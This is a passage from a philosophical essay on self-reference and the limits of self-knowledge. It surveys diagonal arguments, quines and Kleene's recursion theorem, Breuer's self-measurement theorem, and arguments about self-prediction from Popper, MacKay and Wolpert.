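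The paradox does not require the thinker to think of himself as himself. In another of Salmon's examples, Kripke sees a man deep in thought in a mirror and does not realise that he is that man. He then thinks of the number that is 1 if that man is thinking of exactly one number by means of a description and that number is not 1, and is 0 otherwise. If the number is 1, it must be 0, and if it is 0, it must be 1. Like Perry in the supermarket, Kripke does not realise that his thought is about himself, but the contradiction still arises. Salmon locates its source in the relation between concepts and what they are concepts of, and admits that a complete solution needs some further idea. This leaves an unsolved problem about descriptions, in which "I" has no special role.

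### Priest's inclosure schema

Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true, has a more ambitious account of such cases. In his book *Beyond the Limits of Thought*, he argues that all the paradoxes of self-reference have a single structure, the inclosure schema. According to *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013), it has three conditions:

- **Existence:** There is a totality, Ω, of all the things with some property, and Ω meets a further condition, ψ.
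- **Transcendence:** For every part x of Ω that meets ψ, an operation δ produces an object that is not in x.
- **Closure:** That object is nevertheless in Ω.

When x is Ω itself, the object δ(x) is both outside Ω and in it, which is a contradiction. In Russell's paradox, Ω is the totality of all sets, and δ maps any set x to the set of its members that are not members of themselves.

*Kripke's thought-paradox and the 5th antinomy* (Priest, 2015) fits Kripke's puzzle into the schema, and this is the application that comes closest to a knower. Priest adds that standard set theory's way of avoiding Russell's paradox does not obviously apply to Kripke's puzzle.

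One could try to apply the schema to the knowing subject. Let Ω be everything that a certain woman can think about. Let δ map any collection of those things to her thought of that collection as a whole, and suppose that this thought is never in the collection. Each time she surveys what she can think about, she produces one more thing to survey, and one might be tempted to call this extra thing the subject.

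But Closure places the extra thing *inside* Ω, among the things she can think about, whereas the elusiveness claim needs something that always stays outside. Someone who accepts true contradictions, as Priest does, can conclude that the extra thing is both inside and outside. Everyone else will conclude that there is no totality of "everything she can think about", or that the operation does not always work. The subject is not simply absent from what she can know on any of these views. Transcendence also assumes that a thought is never in the collection it is about, which is the irreflexivity premise again, applied to thoughts.

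Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, connects the schema with AI systems that rewrite themselves. Perrier describes such a system with three operations: one updates the system, one labels its parts to tell them apart, and one uses the labels to form a self-description. In the systems Perrier focuses on, the update disturbs every labelled part, so updating the system and then describing it usually gives a different result from describing it and then applying the update to the description.

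A very small system meets these conditions. It stores two numbers, its update swaps them, and its self-description keeps the first number and replaces the second with 0. Suppose it starts with (3, 5). After the update it contains (5, 3), and its self-description is (5, 0). If the self-description comes first, the result is (3, 0), which the update turns into (0, 3).

Perrier treats the new self-description, (5, 0), as an inclosure. It is one of the system's possible self-descriptions, which provides Closure, and it differs from the updated old one, (0, 3), which is supposed to provide Transcendence. But Priest's condition requires an object that lies outside *every* suitable part of the totality, and (5, 0) differs from just one thing. The system also forms (5, 0) itself, so nothing here is beyond its powers of description. The result may matter to Perrier's main question, what makes a self-modifying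 system the same system over time, but it isn't a diagonal argument in the sense that line 2 requires.

### Fixed points as successful self-reference

The biologist Francisco Varela and the mathematician Louis Kauffman also connected Lawvere's theorem with living and thinking systems, but they were interested in its positive form, in which fixed points exist and self-reference works.

Varela started from the calculus in George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form*, which has two values, marked and unmarked, and in which crossing a boundary turns each into the other. An expression J that equals its own crossing can have neither value. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that J can be read as a pattern that alternates between the two. Varela added a third value, the "autonomous" one, to stand for an expression that re-enters itself. He regarded it as the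 abstract signature of autonomy, and thought that a living cell, whose processes produce the organisation that carries them out, was the same thing in molecular form.

The third value gives crossing a fixed point. But, as with the liar paradox, a third value does not completely solve the problem, and the calculus still has to leave out the functions that lack a fixed point.

In *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (2009), Kauffman defines a reflexive domain, roughly a collection whose members correspond to all the permitted transformations of that collection. The positive form of Lawvere's theorem then implies that every permitted transformation has a fixed point, as in Scott's domains.

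Kauffman calls such fixed points "eigenforms". For example, if we set a pocket calculator to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739, whatever number we started with, and pressing the key again changes nothing. In *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015), Kauffman extends the idea to objects in general, which he treats as "tokens" for behaviour that has become stable in this way.

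The theorem about reflexive domains is proved, but extending it to cells, objects and selves is an analogy, because it would take a separate argument to show that the states of an organism form a reflexive domain. Varela was careful about this in his most mathematical work on the subject, *Self reference and fixed points* (1984), written with Jorge Soto-Andrade. The paper proves a stronger version of Lawvere's theorem. It also conjectures a converse, that any structure in which every permitted function has a fixed point inherits this feature from a reflexive domain, and proves it for one kind of ordered structure. The abstract mentions biology only as something the paper "briefly" considers.

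If the analogy did hold, it would count against line 5. In a reflexive domain, the members represent every permitted transformation of the domain, so no permitted transformation is left over to identify with the subject.

### What Ann believes that Bob assumes

The closest rigorous result about knowers comes from game theory, where each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published it in 2006. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* shows how the result fits Lawvere's pattern.

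Suppose that Ann and Bob can each be in various states, and that each person's state determines which of the other's states they consider possible. A person *believes* a property if every state they consider possible for the other has that property. They *assume* a property if the states they consider possible are exactly the ones that have it. If Ann thinks that Bob may be in state 1 or state 2 and in no other, she believes every property that both states have, but she assumes only the property that those two states have and all his other states lack.

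Call a state of Ann's "returned" if it treats as possible at least one state of Bob's that treats it as possible in turn. Now suppose that in some state, a, Ann believes that Bob assumes that her state is not returned. Suppose also that a treats at least one of Bob's states as possible. Then:

1. Every state of Bob's that a treats as possible treats as possible exactly those states of Ann's that are not returned.
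2. If a is returned, one of these states of Bob's treats a as possible. By line 1, a is then not returned.
3. If a is not returned, then by line 1 all of these states of Bob's treat a as possible. There is at least one of them, so a is returned.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so Ann cannot be in a state like a.

So no model of Ann and Bob contains a state for every assumption that can be stated in the model's ordinary logical language. Either Bob has no state that assumes Ann's state is not returned, or he has one but Ann has no state that assumes he is in such a state.

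Abramsky and Zvesper reduce this to a result about one person. They link one of Ann's states to another whenever Ann, in the first state, considers possible a state of Bob's in which he considers the second possible. The diagonal argument then applies to Ann's linked states. The argument also works with a longer chain, in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Cleo assumes something about Ann.

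Unlike a table of 1s and 0s, this theorem has premises about believers, which the argument for elusiveness seems to need. But it shows only that one complicated assumption is missing. It does not prevent Ann and Bob from having true beliefs about each other. *Believing* a property is also much easier than assuming it. If Ann is in a state where she treats only one of Bob's states as possible, she believes every property that his state has.

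The limit also disappears when the players' language has no way to say "not". Under fairly mild conditions, every operation on statements that can be defined in such a language has a fixed point. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model with a state for every assumption that can be expressed without negation, including assumptions about what the other player believes and assumes.

Abramsky and Zvesper build models of this kind level by level. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two strategies. Ann's opinion about Bob's strategy is the nonempty set of strategies she treats as possible, and there are three such sets. Her opinion about both Bob's strategy and his opinion of hers is a nonempty set drawn from 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, and there are 63 such sets. The numbers grow enormously, but in some settings the finite levels have a limit that contains a state for every permitted assumption.

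The one-person version of such a model even has a state in which the believer considers only that state possible, much like a set whose only member is itself. A believer in that state would assume exactly the state she was in. So the best theorem about believers allows for a believer whose own state is fully present to her.

### A remainder that moves

The defender's best reply is that the subject is whatever the mind's representing leaves out on each occasion, rather than any particular property. When the mind turns to represent what it left out, something else is left out instead.

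In *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles (2025) borrows Douglas Hofstadter's word "jootsing", which means jumping out of the system, as when a player stops following the rules of a game and starts to change them. Rickles thinks people can do this without end but can never get behind the curtain that hides the knower, because every attempt creates another curtain with another unknown knower behind it.

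Rickles calls the knowing subject's inability to observe itself a theorem, but does not use a diagonal proof. Rickles argues that knowing is a relation that needs two things, so a knower who tried to know itself would have to split off a part that stays unknown. This amounts to the premise that knower and known must be different things, which Rickles illustrates with the traditional example of the eye that cannot see itself directly.

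A diagonal argument might still support the moving curtain. As Spivack emphasises, adding a row to capture the missing pattern creates a new diagonal and a new missing pattern. The reply also deals with the objection that the missing property changes with the scheme, because a role can pass from one thing to another, just as "the next customer" is a different person every few minutes.

But even if something always fills a role, nothing need fill it permanently. Every finite list of whole numbers leaves out the number one greater than its largest, but that number can appear on another list. Nor is the role mysterious, since we can describe it in advance and work out which number fills it for any list. Similarly, we can describe the property missing from any scheme as its reversed diagonal, and find it once we have the table. The defender can correctly answer that whoever does this is using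 a further scheme, but then the limit applies only to what one scheme can represent by its own rule. Another person can represent the missing property, or the same person can do so later.

A more serious problem is that the reply involves two roles, *the one now doing the representing* and *the property now left out*, and the fact that both move doesn't make them the same.

The office keys example separates the moving remainder from the one doing the representing. When Dan joined the firm, he supplied the pattern that the other three lists had left out and added himself to it. If the remainder were the one doing the representing, it should now be Dan. But Dan's list includes Dan, so the new missing pattern leaves him out and picks out only Ben and Cleo.

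The two roles coincide in one case, where each new list covers everybody who came before but never its own author. Then nobody is on their own list, the reversed diagonal picks out everybody, and each list omits at least its own author. Ryle described self-knowledge this way when he argued that a commentary on one's own performances always omits one performance, itself, which only a later commentary can cover. That would give Rickles the curtain. But this is Thomson's room without the mirrors, in which nobody sees themselves because we stipulated it. Some commentaries also do cover themselves. A diarist who ends the day with "This is the last sentence I shall write tonight" has written about that very sentence, and if she writes nothing more that night, it is true.

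## Systems that describe or measure themselves

Whether a system can hold a complete account of itself depends on what the account has to cover. A chess computer's program stays the same throughout a game, but its present state, which includes the position on the board and the moves it is comparing, keeps changing. A theorem from the 1930s guarantees that a system can have a complete account of its own program, but a complete account of its own present state is harder to obtain.

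### A program that prints its own text

A program may seem unable to print its own text, because a program that stores a text and a command to print it is longer than that text. Storing the longer text makes the program longer again, and so on without end.

The solution is to use one stored text for two purposes. Here is an example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = {!r}; print(s.format(s))'; print(s.format(s))
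```

1. The program stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`. This text is a template for the whole program, with a slot, `{!r}`, where the stored text should go.
2. The command `s.format(s)` fills the slot with the template itself, in quotation marks.
3. The command `print` displays the result, which is the original line, character for character.

The program uses the stored text both as a template to follow and as data to copy into the template's slot. The text has 28 characters and the program has 54, so the program can produce a full copy of itself without containing one. Quine's sentence about falsehood uses the same method, appending a phrase to its own quotation, and programmers call self-printing programs "quines" after him.

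A program can measure its own text as well as print it. If we change `print(s.format(s))` to `print(len(s.format(s)))` in both places, the new program prints 64, the number of characters it contains.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is always possible. Let f be any computation that takes the text of a program and a further input. According to Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that, given any input x, does exactly what f does when given e's own text and x. The proof is short:

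1. For any program p that takes two inputs, let D(p) be the program that takes x and runs p on the text of p and x.
2. Let q be the program that takes a text p and an input x, writes out D(p), and computes f(D(p), x).
3. Let e be D(q). Given x, e runs q on the text of q and x.
4. By line 2, the result is f(D(q), x), which is f(e, x).

Line 3 applies a program to its own text, as diagonal arguments do. No contradiction follows because e, like the earlier program written to reverse its own output, may run forever and so need not meet the diagonal conditions.

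The self-description claim is therefore false of programs, since a self-printing program prints a complete description of itself. Like the thermostat, it does not know that the description is its own.

The mathematician John von Neumann used a similar idea in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. Its tape describes these three parts but not itself. The controller has the constructor build new parts and the copier duplicate the tape, then puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the tape also had to describe itself, the description would never end, but it doesn't have to, because the copier can duplicate a tape without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in much the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

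These descriptions leave out the machine's present state. The Python program prints the same line regardless of the time or the processor's temperature. Similarly, when a neural network outputs its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, that output does not describe what the network is computing at that moment.

### Royce's map of England

A complete account of a system's present state must also describe itself if it is part of the system. The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899). He imagined that someone levels a piece of ground in England and draws on it a perfect map of England, which shows every marking on the country's surface. The map is one of those markings, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a smaller one still, without end. An observer who found a last map with no map inside it would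 know that the map-maker had failed. Royce added that the maps would cluster around a point that one could locate exactly.

We can find this point for a simpler country, a straight road 100 km long. A map of the road at a scale of 1:100 is 1 km long. Suppose that it lies on the road itself, from kilometre 3 to kilometre 4, and faces the same way. The place at kilometre x then appears on the map at kilometre 3 + x/100. A place lies on its own image if

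x = 3 + x/100

Subtracting x/100 from both sides gives 0.99x = 3, so x is about 3.03 km. The maps within maps close in on this point. The map's image of itself runs from 3.03 to 3.04 km and is 10 metres long. The next image runs from 3.0303 to 3.0304 km and is 10 centimetres long, and the one after that is a millimetre long. Only one place can lie on its own image, because the map shrinks every distance to a hundredth of its length. If there were two, they would have to be a hundred times closer together than they are.

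A map lying on the ground it depicts has a fixed point, which lies exactly at the place it represents. This point helps to locate the map within its own picture of the road, and could serve as the dot missing from Lewis's portable map. But an ordinary printed map leaves itself out, so it does not show which point this is. If someone moves the map so that it starts at kilometre 50, the printing stays the same but the fixed point moves to about kilometre 50.5. If the map is laid along the same line but beyond the end of the road, no place on the road lies on its own image. The fixed point depends on where the map is and does not require anyone to be standing there.

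A physical map could not be perfect in Royce's sense. The image after the millimetre-long one would be a hundredth of a millimetre long, smaller than a dot of ink. Royce acknowledged that no human being could draw such a map, but he did not think endlessness made the idea incoherent. The mathematician Richard Dedekind had defined an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one-to-one with those of only part of itself. Doubling, for instance, pairs each whole number with an even number and leaves out the odd numbers.

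Dedekind's own example was the collection of everything he could think about. He matched each thing in it with the thought that he could think about that thing. These thoughts also belong to the collection, but some of its members, such as "my own Ego", are not thoughts of this kind. Dedekind therefore put the self among the objects of his thought, which is the opposite of what Schopenhauer would have done. Royce added a question mark after "Ego" when he quoted the proof.

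Royce concluded that the self, if it is anything final at all, must be a system that represents itself in this way "in its complete expression". He added that our mental life from one moment to the next is not like this. The qualification matters because if a knower has only finitely many parts, no smaller portion of it can map the whole part by part.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a limit on measurement from inside a system. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. The result applies in both classical and quantum physics, and whether or not the laws are deterministic. In outline, the argument is:

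1. An observer can register a difference only by being in different states herself.
2. If a system contains the observer and something else that can vary independently, it has at least two states in which she is the same and only the rest differs.
3. By line 1, she registers the same thing in both.
4. So she cannot distinguish them.

Suppose a system consists of two switches and a lamp, and the switches are an observer's record. Each switch is at 0 or 1, and the lamp is off (0) or on (1). The system has eight states, each written as three bits with the switches first and the lamp last, but the two-bit record has only four readings.

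| Record | States of the whole system that fit it |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 |

As with the filing cabinet, the limit comes from counting, since four readings are too few to distinguish eight states. The argument doesn't apply anything to itself or reverse a diagonal. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case in the same way, noting that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the system that contains her.

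The limit disappears if the lamp does not vary independently. Suppose the wiring turns the lamp on exactly when the two switches differ. The system has only four possible states, 000, 011, 101 and 110, and each corresponds to a different reading. An observer who knows the wiring can therefore work out the complete present state of the system, including her own record. Being inside a system does not by itself rule out complete knowledge of it.

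The observer in the original example misses the state of the lamp. Every row of the table gives both switches correctly, so if the observer is her record, her own state is the one thing she never gets wrong. This is almost the opposite of the elusiveness claim, despite the title of Breuer's paper.

An observer may be more than her record, as a thermostat is more than its display. If the lamp is part of the observer, she does miss part of herself, but not the part that does the recording. A different record, made up of the lamp and one switch, would miss the other switch instead, so the theorem does not imply that any particular part must always stay hidden.

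Counting is less decisive when a record is infinite. Suppose the observer has a notebook with infinitely many numbered pages and a single digit on each. To record the lamp's state, she moves every digit forward one page and writes the state on page 1. The notebook now contains the lamp's state and everything it contained before. If she knows that she has just done this and that the lamp has not changed since, she knows the complete present state of the notebook and the lamp. Breuer's theorem still holds, because the notebook would look the same in possible states where page 1 does not match the lamp, but she has good reason to rule those states out.

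### What an inside observer should be able to do

Muciño, Okon and Sudarsky (2021), in *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics*, object that Breuer's theorem depends on a "highly contentious requirement", namely that an apparatus's own state alone must reveal the state of the whole system. Even an apparatus with enough parts to encode everything outside it could not meet this requirement, because its own state does not establish that those parts match anything outside.

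This objection seems right, and it applies to ordinary measurement too. A carpenter's note that reads "80 cm" does not by itself establish that any table is 80 cm long. The reader also has to know that the carpenter measured a table and wrote down the result, just as the surveyor had to know where the landmarks were to work out the camera's position. If every record had to pass Breuer's test without such background knowledge, nobody could learn the length of a table either, and that failure would have nothing to do with self-observation.

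Muciño and colleagues criticize relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which a physical system has a state only relative to another system. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who proposed it, argued that nobody can fully describe an interaction they take part in, because it makes no sense to be correlated with oneself. He cited Breuer's theorem in support. Muciño and colleagues answer that an observer's parts are correlated with each other, since her left hand is never more than two metres from her right. They also doubt that a limit on what she can describe could explain a change in what physically happens.

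*Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that others have also challenged the use of such theorems here, and takes it as an axiom that a system cannot measure itself. The axiom makes the assumption explicit, but it restates the irreflexivity premise in physical terms and needs separate justification.

*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) cites Breuer's theorem as evidence that observations of a system containing the observer are always uncertain. It also compares the most basic kind of awareness to an eye that cannot see itself. The theorem does not support that comparison, because all the uncertainty in the switches example is about the lamp.

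Quantum physics adds a further difficulty. Physicists can prepare two particles so that certain measurements on them always give matching results. The pair may be in a superposition of the two matching outcomes, or it may have one outcome or the other, like a pair of coins placed both heads up or both tails up. Measurements on one particle alone have the same statistics in both cases, so only measurements that involve both particles can reveal the difference. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, applied this to an apparatus and the object it measures. The apparatus is like one particle of the pair, so it cannot determine which kind of state the two are in. An outside observer with access to both could, in principle, find out.

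*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes this conclusion. It argues that when an observer repeats an experiment many times, examining the sequence of individual results can reveal a difference that the overall statistics hide.

Others thought self-measurement might be an advantage. The philosopher David Albert argued in the 1980s that a quantum automaton could know things about itself that no outside observer could know. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) rejects the usual conclusions from such cases. It accepts that we could predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, such as position and momentum, but denies that we could know both at once.

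### Measurement as a paradox of self-reference

Some authors have tried to connect self-measurement more directly with the logical paradoxes, starting from the measurement problem. In standard quantum theory, an undisturbed system evolves smoothly, often into a superposition of different outcomes, yet a measurement gives a single result. The theory does not specify exactly what counts as a measurement.

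*Logical Self Reference, Set Theoretical Paradoxes and the Measurement Problem* (Dalla Chiara, 1977) treats the measurement problem as a question of "semantical closure", or how far a consistent theory can also cover the objects and concepts people use to talk about it from outside. Its answer is modeled on Tarski's theorem that defining truth for a theory takes a stronger theory. Quantum theory can describe any apparatus as a physical object, but an apparatus described this way cannot also be the one that turns a superposition into a single result. That takes another apparatus, outside the system being described.

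Even if this is right, it does not make any apparatus unobservable, because another apparatus can always measure the one that was left out. The comparison with Tarski is also imperfect, because a physical theory that describes the whole process of measurement involves no contradiction, unlike a theory that defines its own truth. As Muciño and colleagues point out, pilot-wave theory and objective collapse models account for the evidence behind quantum mechanics without letting observers disagree about what happened. In pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions, and in collapse models, superpositions of large objects quickly collapse on their own. Both describe an apparatus with the same laws as everything else.

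Breuer later asked, in *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel* (1999), whether self-reference lies behind both Gödel's theorem and the measurement problem. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves by a diagonal argument that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. In Aerts's model, an observer tests for a property and ends up in a state that indicates yes or no. To observe a property perfectly, it must give the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, and it must be able to swap the roles of yes and no so that it can test for the opposite property.

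Suppose such an observer perfectly observes one of its own properties, and then tests whether it observes that property perfectly. With yes and no exchanged, it reports that it does not. If the report is correct, this was a perfect observation, so the observer should have reported yes. The result resembles the liar paradox, and Aerts concludes that the observer cannot perfectly observe whether it is a perfect observer.

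The premises conflict even before the observer asks about its own perfection. Because the observer is also the system under observation, Aerts requires all its states to give the right answer. But some of its states must also give reversed answers, which are wrong about the original question. No system could meet both requirements for any property. A smoke alarm might have a light that is green when its battery is good and red when it is not, and a switch that swaps the colours. It would fail Aerts's test, yet anyone who could see the switch could read the light correctly. The definition of a perfect self-observer is inconsistent, like the barber's job description. Aerts does allow that real observers can usually be right, and that a second observer could confirm that the first is perfect.

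*Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) uses Yanofsky's version of Lawvere's theorem. The argument can be pictured as a table with a column for each of infinitely many states of a system and a row for each program that computes the result of some measurement on every state. Reversing each result on the diagonal gives a pattern that differs from every row, so no program computes it. If every pattern of results belongs to some possible measurement, then some measurements are not computable.

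Szangolies goes further and argues that carrying out this measurement must change the system's state. The argument is that the result would have to be both yes and no where the measurement's own row meets the diagonal, so the system cannot remain in that state. But no program computes the measurement, so it has no row in the table and the contradiction does not arise. The table also need not contain the observer, so it limits computation, not self-observation in particular.

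### Observers made of particles

Physical laws can limit an observer without any paradox. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies observers in a simple, deterministic classical world of particles, each with a position and a momentum. An observer is a physical system whose record consists of some or all of its own variables. The observer can learn about an object only by interacting with it, and what it learns also depends on how much of its own starting state was fixed in advance.

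Interactions in this world have side effects. Suppose an object has position 4 and momentum 3, and an observer has position 0 and momentum 2 but knows only its position. One interaction adds the object's position to the observer's position and subtracts the observer's momentum from the object's momentum. Afterwards, the observer has position 4 and momentum 2, while the object has position 4 and momentum 1. The observer can read off the object's position, and would get the same answer if it measured again. But even if its record contained its own exact position and momentum, it could work out only that the object's momentum fell by 2, not what that momentum was before or after the interaction.

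The observer could instead swap states with the object. The observer would then have position 4 and momentum 3, a perfect record of the object's original state. But the object would now have position 0 and momentum 2, so a second measurement would give a different result.

Gonda and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general in their model. Observers whose record is their complete state, but who start with only half their variables fixed, can learn an object's exact past state through one suitable interaction and its exact present state through another. If the measurement has to be repeatable, however, they can learn at most half of the object's variables, even though their record leaves out nothing about themselves.

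It disappears when the observer's starting state is completely fixed. In the example, an observer that started with momentum 0 would not disturb the object's momentum. It could then use a second particle, also prepared at position 0 and momentum 0, to record that momentum without disturbing the object's position. This works even if the observer's record contains only its particles' positions, which can specify the complete state of a smaller object but not the observer's own. So in this model, an observer with incomplete self-knowledge can learn everything about an object by a repeatable measurement, which an observer with complete self-knowledge may be unable to do.

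An observer that starts with an unknown momentum might try to overcome the limit by measuring that momentum. An earlier paper on the same model, *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), shows that this does not help if the observer records only positions. The part of the observer that makes the new measurement has an unknown momentum of its own, which disturbs what it measures. The observer may briefly be able to work out the object's position and momentum during the measurement, but it cannot learn a previously unknown state that the object still has when the record is complete. Gonda and colleagues contrast their limits with those Szangolies derives from self-reference. Their own limits come from the interactions the laws allow and from what the observer has to work with at the start.

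## Predicting one's own next action

An agent that tries to forecast its own next action can fail because it may use the forecast to decide what to do, whereas observers made of particles may fail to learn about an object because measuring it disturbs it. Diagonal arguments work by reversing an answer, and the agent can do this itself by acting against its forecast. Diagonal arguments therefore support the self-prediction claim, that no subject can predict itself completely, better than they support any other version of the elusiveness claim.

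### The contrary agent

Suppose that an agent is a computer program that orders either tea or coffee. A predictor is another program, which takes the text of any agent and always outputs either "tea" or "coffee". For any such predictor, we can write an agent that proves it wrong:

1. The agent contains a copy of the predictor.
2. It obtains its own text, which is always possible by Kleene's recursion theorem.
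3. It runs the predictor on that text.
4. If the forecast is "tea", it orders coffee. If the forecast is "coffee", it orders tea.

Since the predictor always answers, the agent always orders a drink, and never the one forecast. So any predictor that always answers is wrong about at least one agent that contains it. The proof follows the same steps as Turing's proof about the halting problem. If the predictor can stay silent, there is no contradiction, since the agent may wait forever for a forecast and order nothing.

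For example, a predictor might count the characters in an agent's text and forecast tea if the number is even. If its contrary agent's text has 300 characters, the predictor forecasts tea and the agent orders coffee. Anyone else who has the text can work this out. A predictor that always outputs "coffee" would be right about this agent, though wrong about its own contrary agent. For any agent that orders a drink, some predictor gets the order right, even though every predictor is wrong about some agent.

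The contrary agent also needs time, because an agent that chooses a drink before the predictor can produce a forecast cannot use the forecast to defy it. Suppose a predictor runs an agent's program for up to a million steps, outputs whatever drink the program has ordered by then, and outputs "tea" if it has not ordered one. This predictor is right about every agent that orders within a million steps, so its contrary agent must take longer than that.

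*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a physical version, a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the forecast "green", and green when the forecast is "red". The box is easy to build and deterministic. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work could calculate the whole future. If such an intellect had to tell the box which of the two colours it would flash next, the forecast would be wrong.

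Ismael gives two reasons why the intellect fails. One is that nothing inside the universe could know enough. However many past events a forecaster knows about, something else, such as a rock flying towards the box, could still change what happens next. The other is that the forecast is one of the causes of the flash, so the forecaster would first have to forecast its own forecast. The second reason matters more here because even if the forecaster knew everything about the box and nothing arrived from outside, both of its possible answers would still be wrong.

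The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people think they are free because, in general, they have no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to decide. Ismael replies that a quicker method would make no difference, since people could always respond to its result by doing the opposite.

### Popper's predicting machines

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine cannot predict all of its own future states, even if classical physics is true. One of his arguments uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose we ask a machine today whether it will be able to prove, tomorrow, that the information it has by then is consistent. Popper thought the machine could not settle this in advance. But a mathematical question can be undecidable without making the machine's behaviour unpredictable. For example, a machine that prints "no answer" to every mathematical question can correctly predict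 that it will print "no answer" tomorrow.

Popper also argued that a machine cannot keep a description of itself up to date, because producing or receiving the description changes what it describes. This argument is closer to the contrary agent case, but it does not show that every machine fails to predict its own next action. The pedestrian signal can count down to its own next change without an up-to-date description of its internal workings.

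According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), Popper held that nobody within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could state today exactly what she will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Partial prediction is still possible, since a student who does not yet know the capital of Mongolia may correctly predict that she will know it by Friday.

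Takács goes further and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, and that an omniscient predictor could not exist "even in a Platonic sense". The contrary agent does not support these conclusions, because it is a deterministic program, and an onlooker can predict every drink it orders without telling it the predictions.

### MacKay's forecast of a choice

The British physicist Donald MacKay thought that even a perfect forecast of a choice need not bind the person choosing. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who knows exactly what a man's brain is about to do, writes it down and shows him the page. If the page describes the man's breathing, reading it may change his breathing, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be true once the man has read it. MacKay thought the scientist could not do this for the part of the brain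 that will store the man's belief in the page, because believing the page changes that part. The description may be correct as long as the scientist keeps it private, but the man would be wrong to believe it.

MacKay's claim that the scientist cannot allow for the effect of the belief is too strong. The scientist needs a fixed point, a description that, when the man believes it, puts his brain into the state it describes. Logic neither guarantees nor excludes such a description. The philosopher John Thorp raised a similar objection, that some brain state might accompany knowing that one is in that state.

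According to C. Tinker's defence of MacKay, reproduced in *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011), MacKay also answered that an adjusted forecast of this kind is true only if the man believes it. He would be right to believe it, but he would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because his disbelief would make it false. So there is no forecast that he ought to accept regardless of what he thinks.

We can check this by listing the ways someone might react to the forecast "You will order fish", if the only other dish is soup:

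| If she believes it, she orders | If she disbelieves it, she orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fish | fish | She would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it |
| fish | soup | She would be right either way |
| soup | fish | She would be wrong either way |
| soup | soup | She would be wrong to believe it and right to disbelieve it |

MacKay's argument works only for the cases in the second and third rows. A woman who loves fish and does not care about forecasts is in the first row, where she would be correct to believe the forecast, yet her choice seems as free as anyone's. MacKay could reply that he means a complete description of her brain, which includes the fact that she does not believe the description. She cannot correctly believe that whole description, but it implies that she will order fish, and she can correctly believe that.

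William Hasker objected that a good enough forecaster could also work out whether the man would believe the forecast. If he was certain to believe it, making it false would not be up to him. MacKay replied that Hasker confused what the man can believe with what he is rationally obliged to believe. The distinction is sound, but it does not support the self-prediction claim, because a man who believes a true forecast of his own action has a correct forecast whether or not he was obliged to accept it.

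### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert looks for limits on prediction that do not depend on how a predictor works. He starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe and defines an *inference device* as a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. The setup function X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it is set to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

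Let Γ be any quantity that takes at least two values across the histories. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with that setup, the device answers yes if Γ = γ and no otherwise.

An example in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, has only three histories. If we let the quantity be the state of the sky at noon, it looks like this:

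| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
| b | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| c | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

The device weakly infers the sky, because each question has a setup in which the answer is always right. The definition is permissive enough that the device meets it for the question "Will it be clear?" even though nobody ever sets it to answer that question before a clear noon.

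Wolpert's first theorem is that for every device, there is a two-valued quantity that the device does not weakly infer. The proof uses the device's own answer, Y, as the quantity. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it always answers the question "Is your answer no?" correctly. In that setup, it would answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

The second theorem is about two devices. They are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur in the same history as every setup of the other. No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's answers:

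1. If Bob's device infers Alice's answer, some setup makes his answer always the same as hers.
2. If Alice's device infers Bob's answer, some setup makes her answer always the opposite of his.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history.
4. In that history, the two answers are both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

Either device may still infer the other's answer, as long as this is not mutual.

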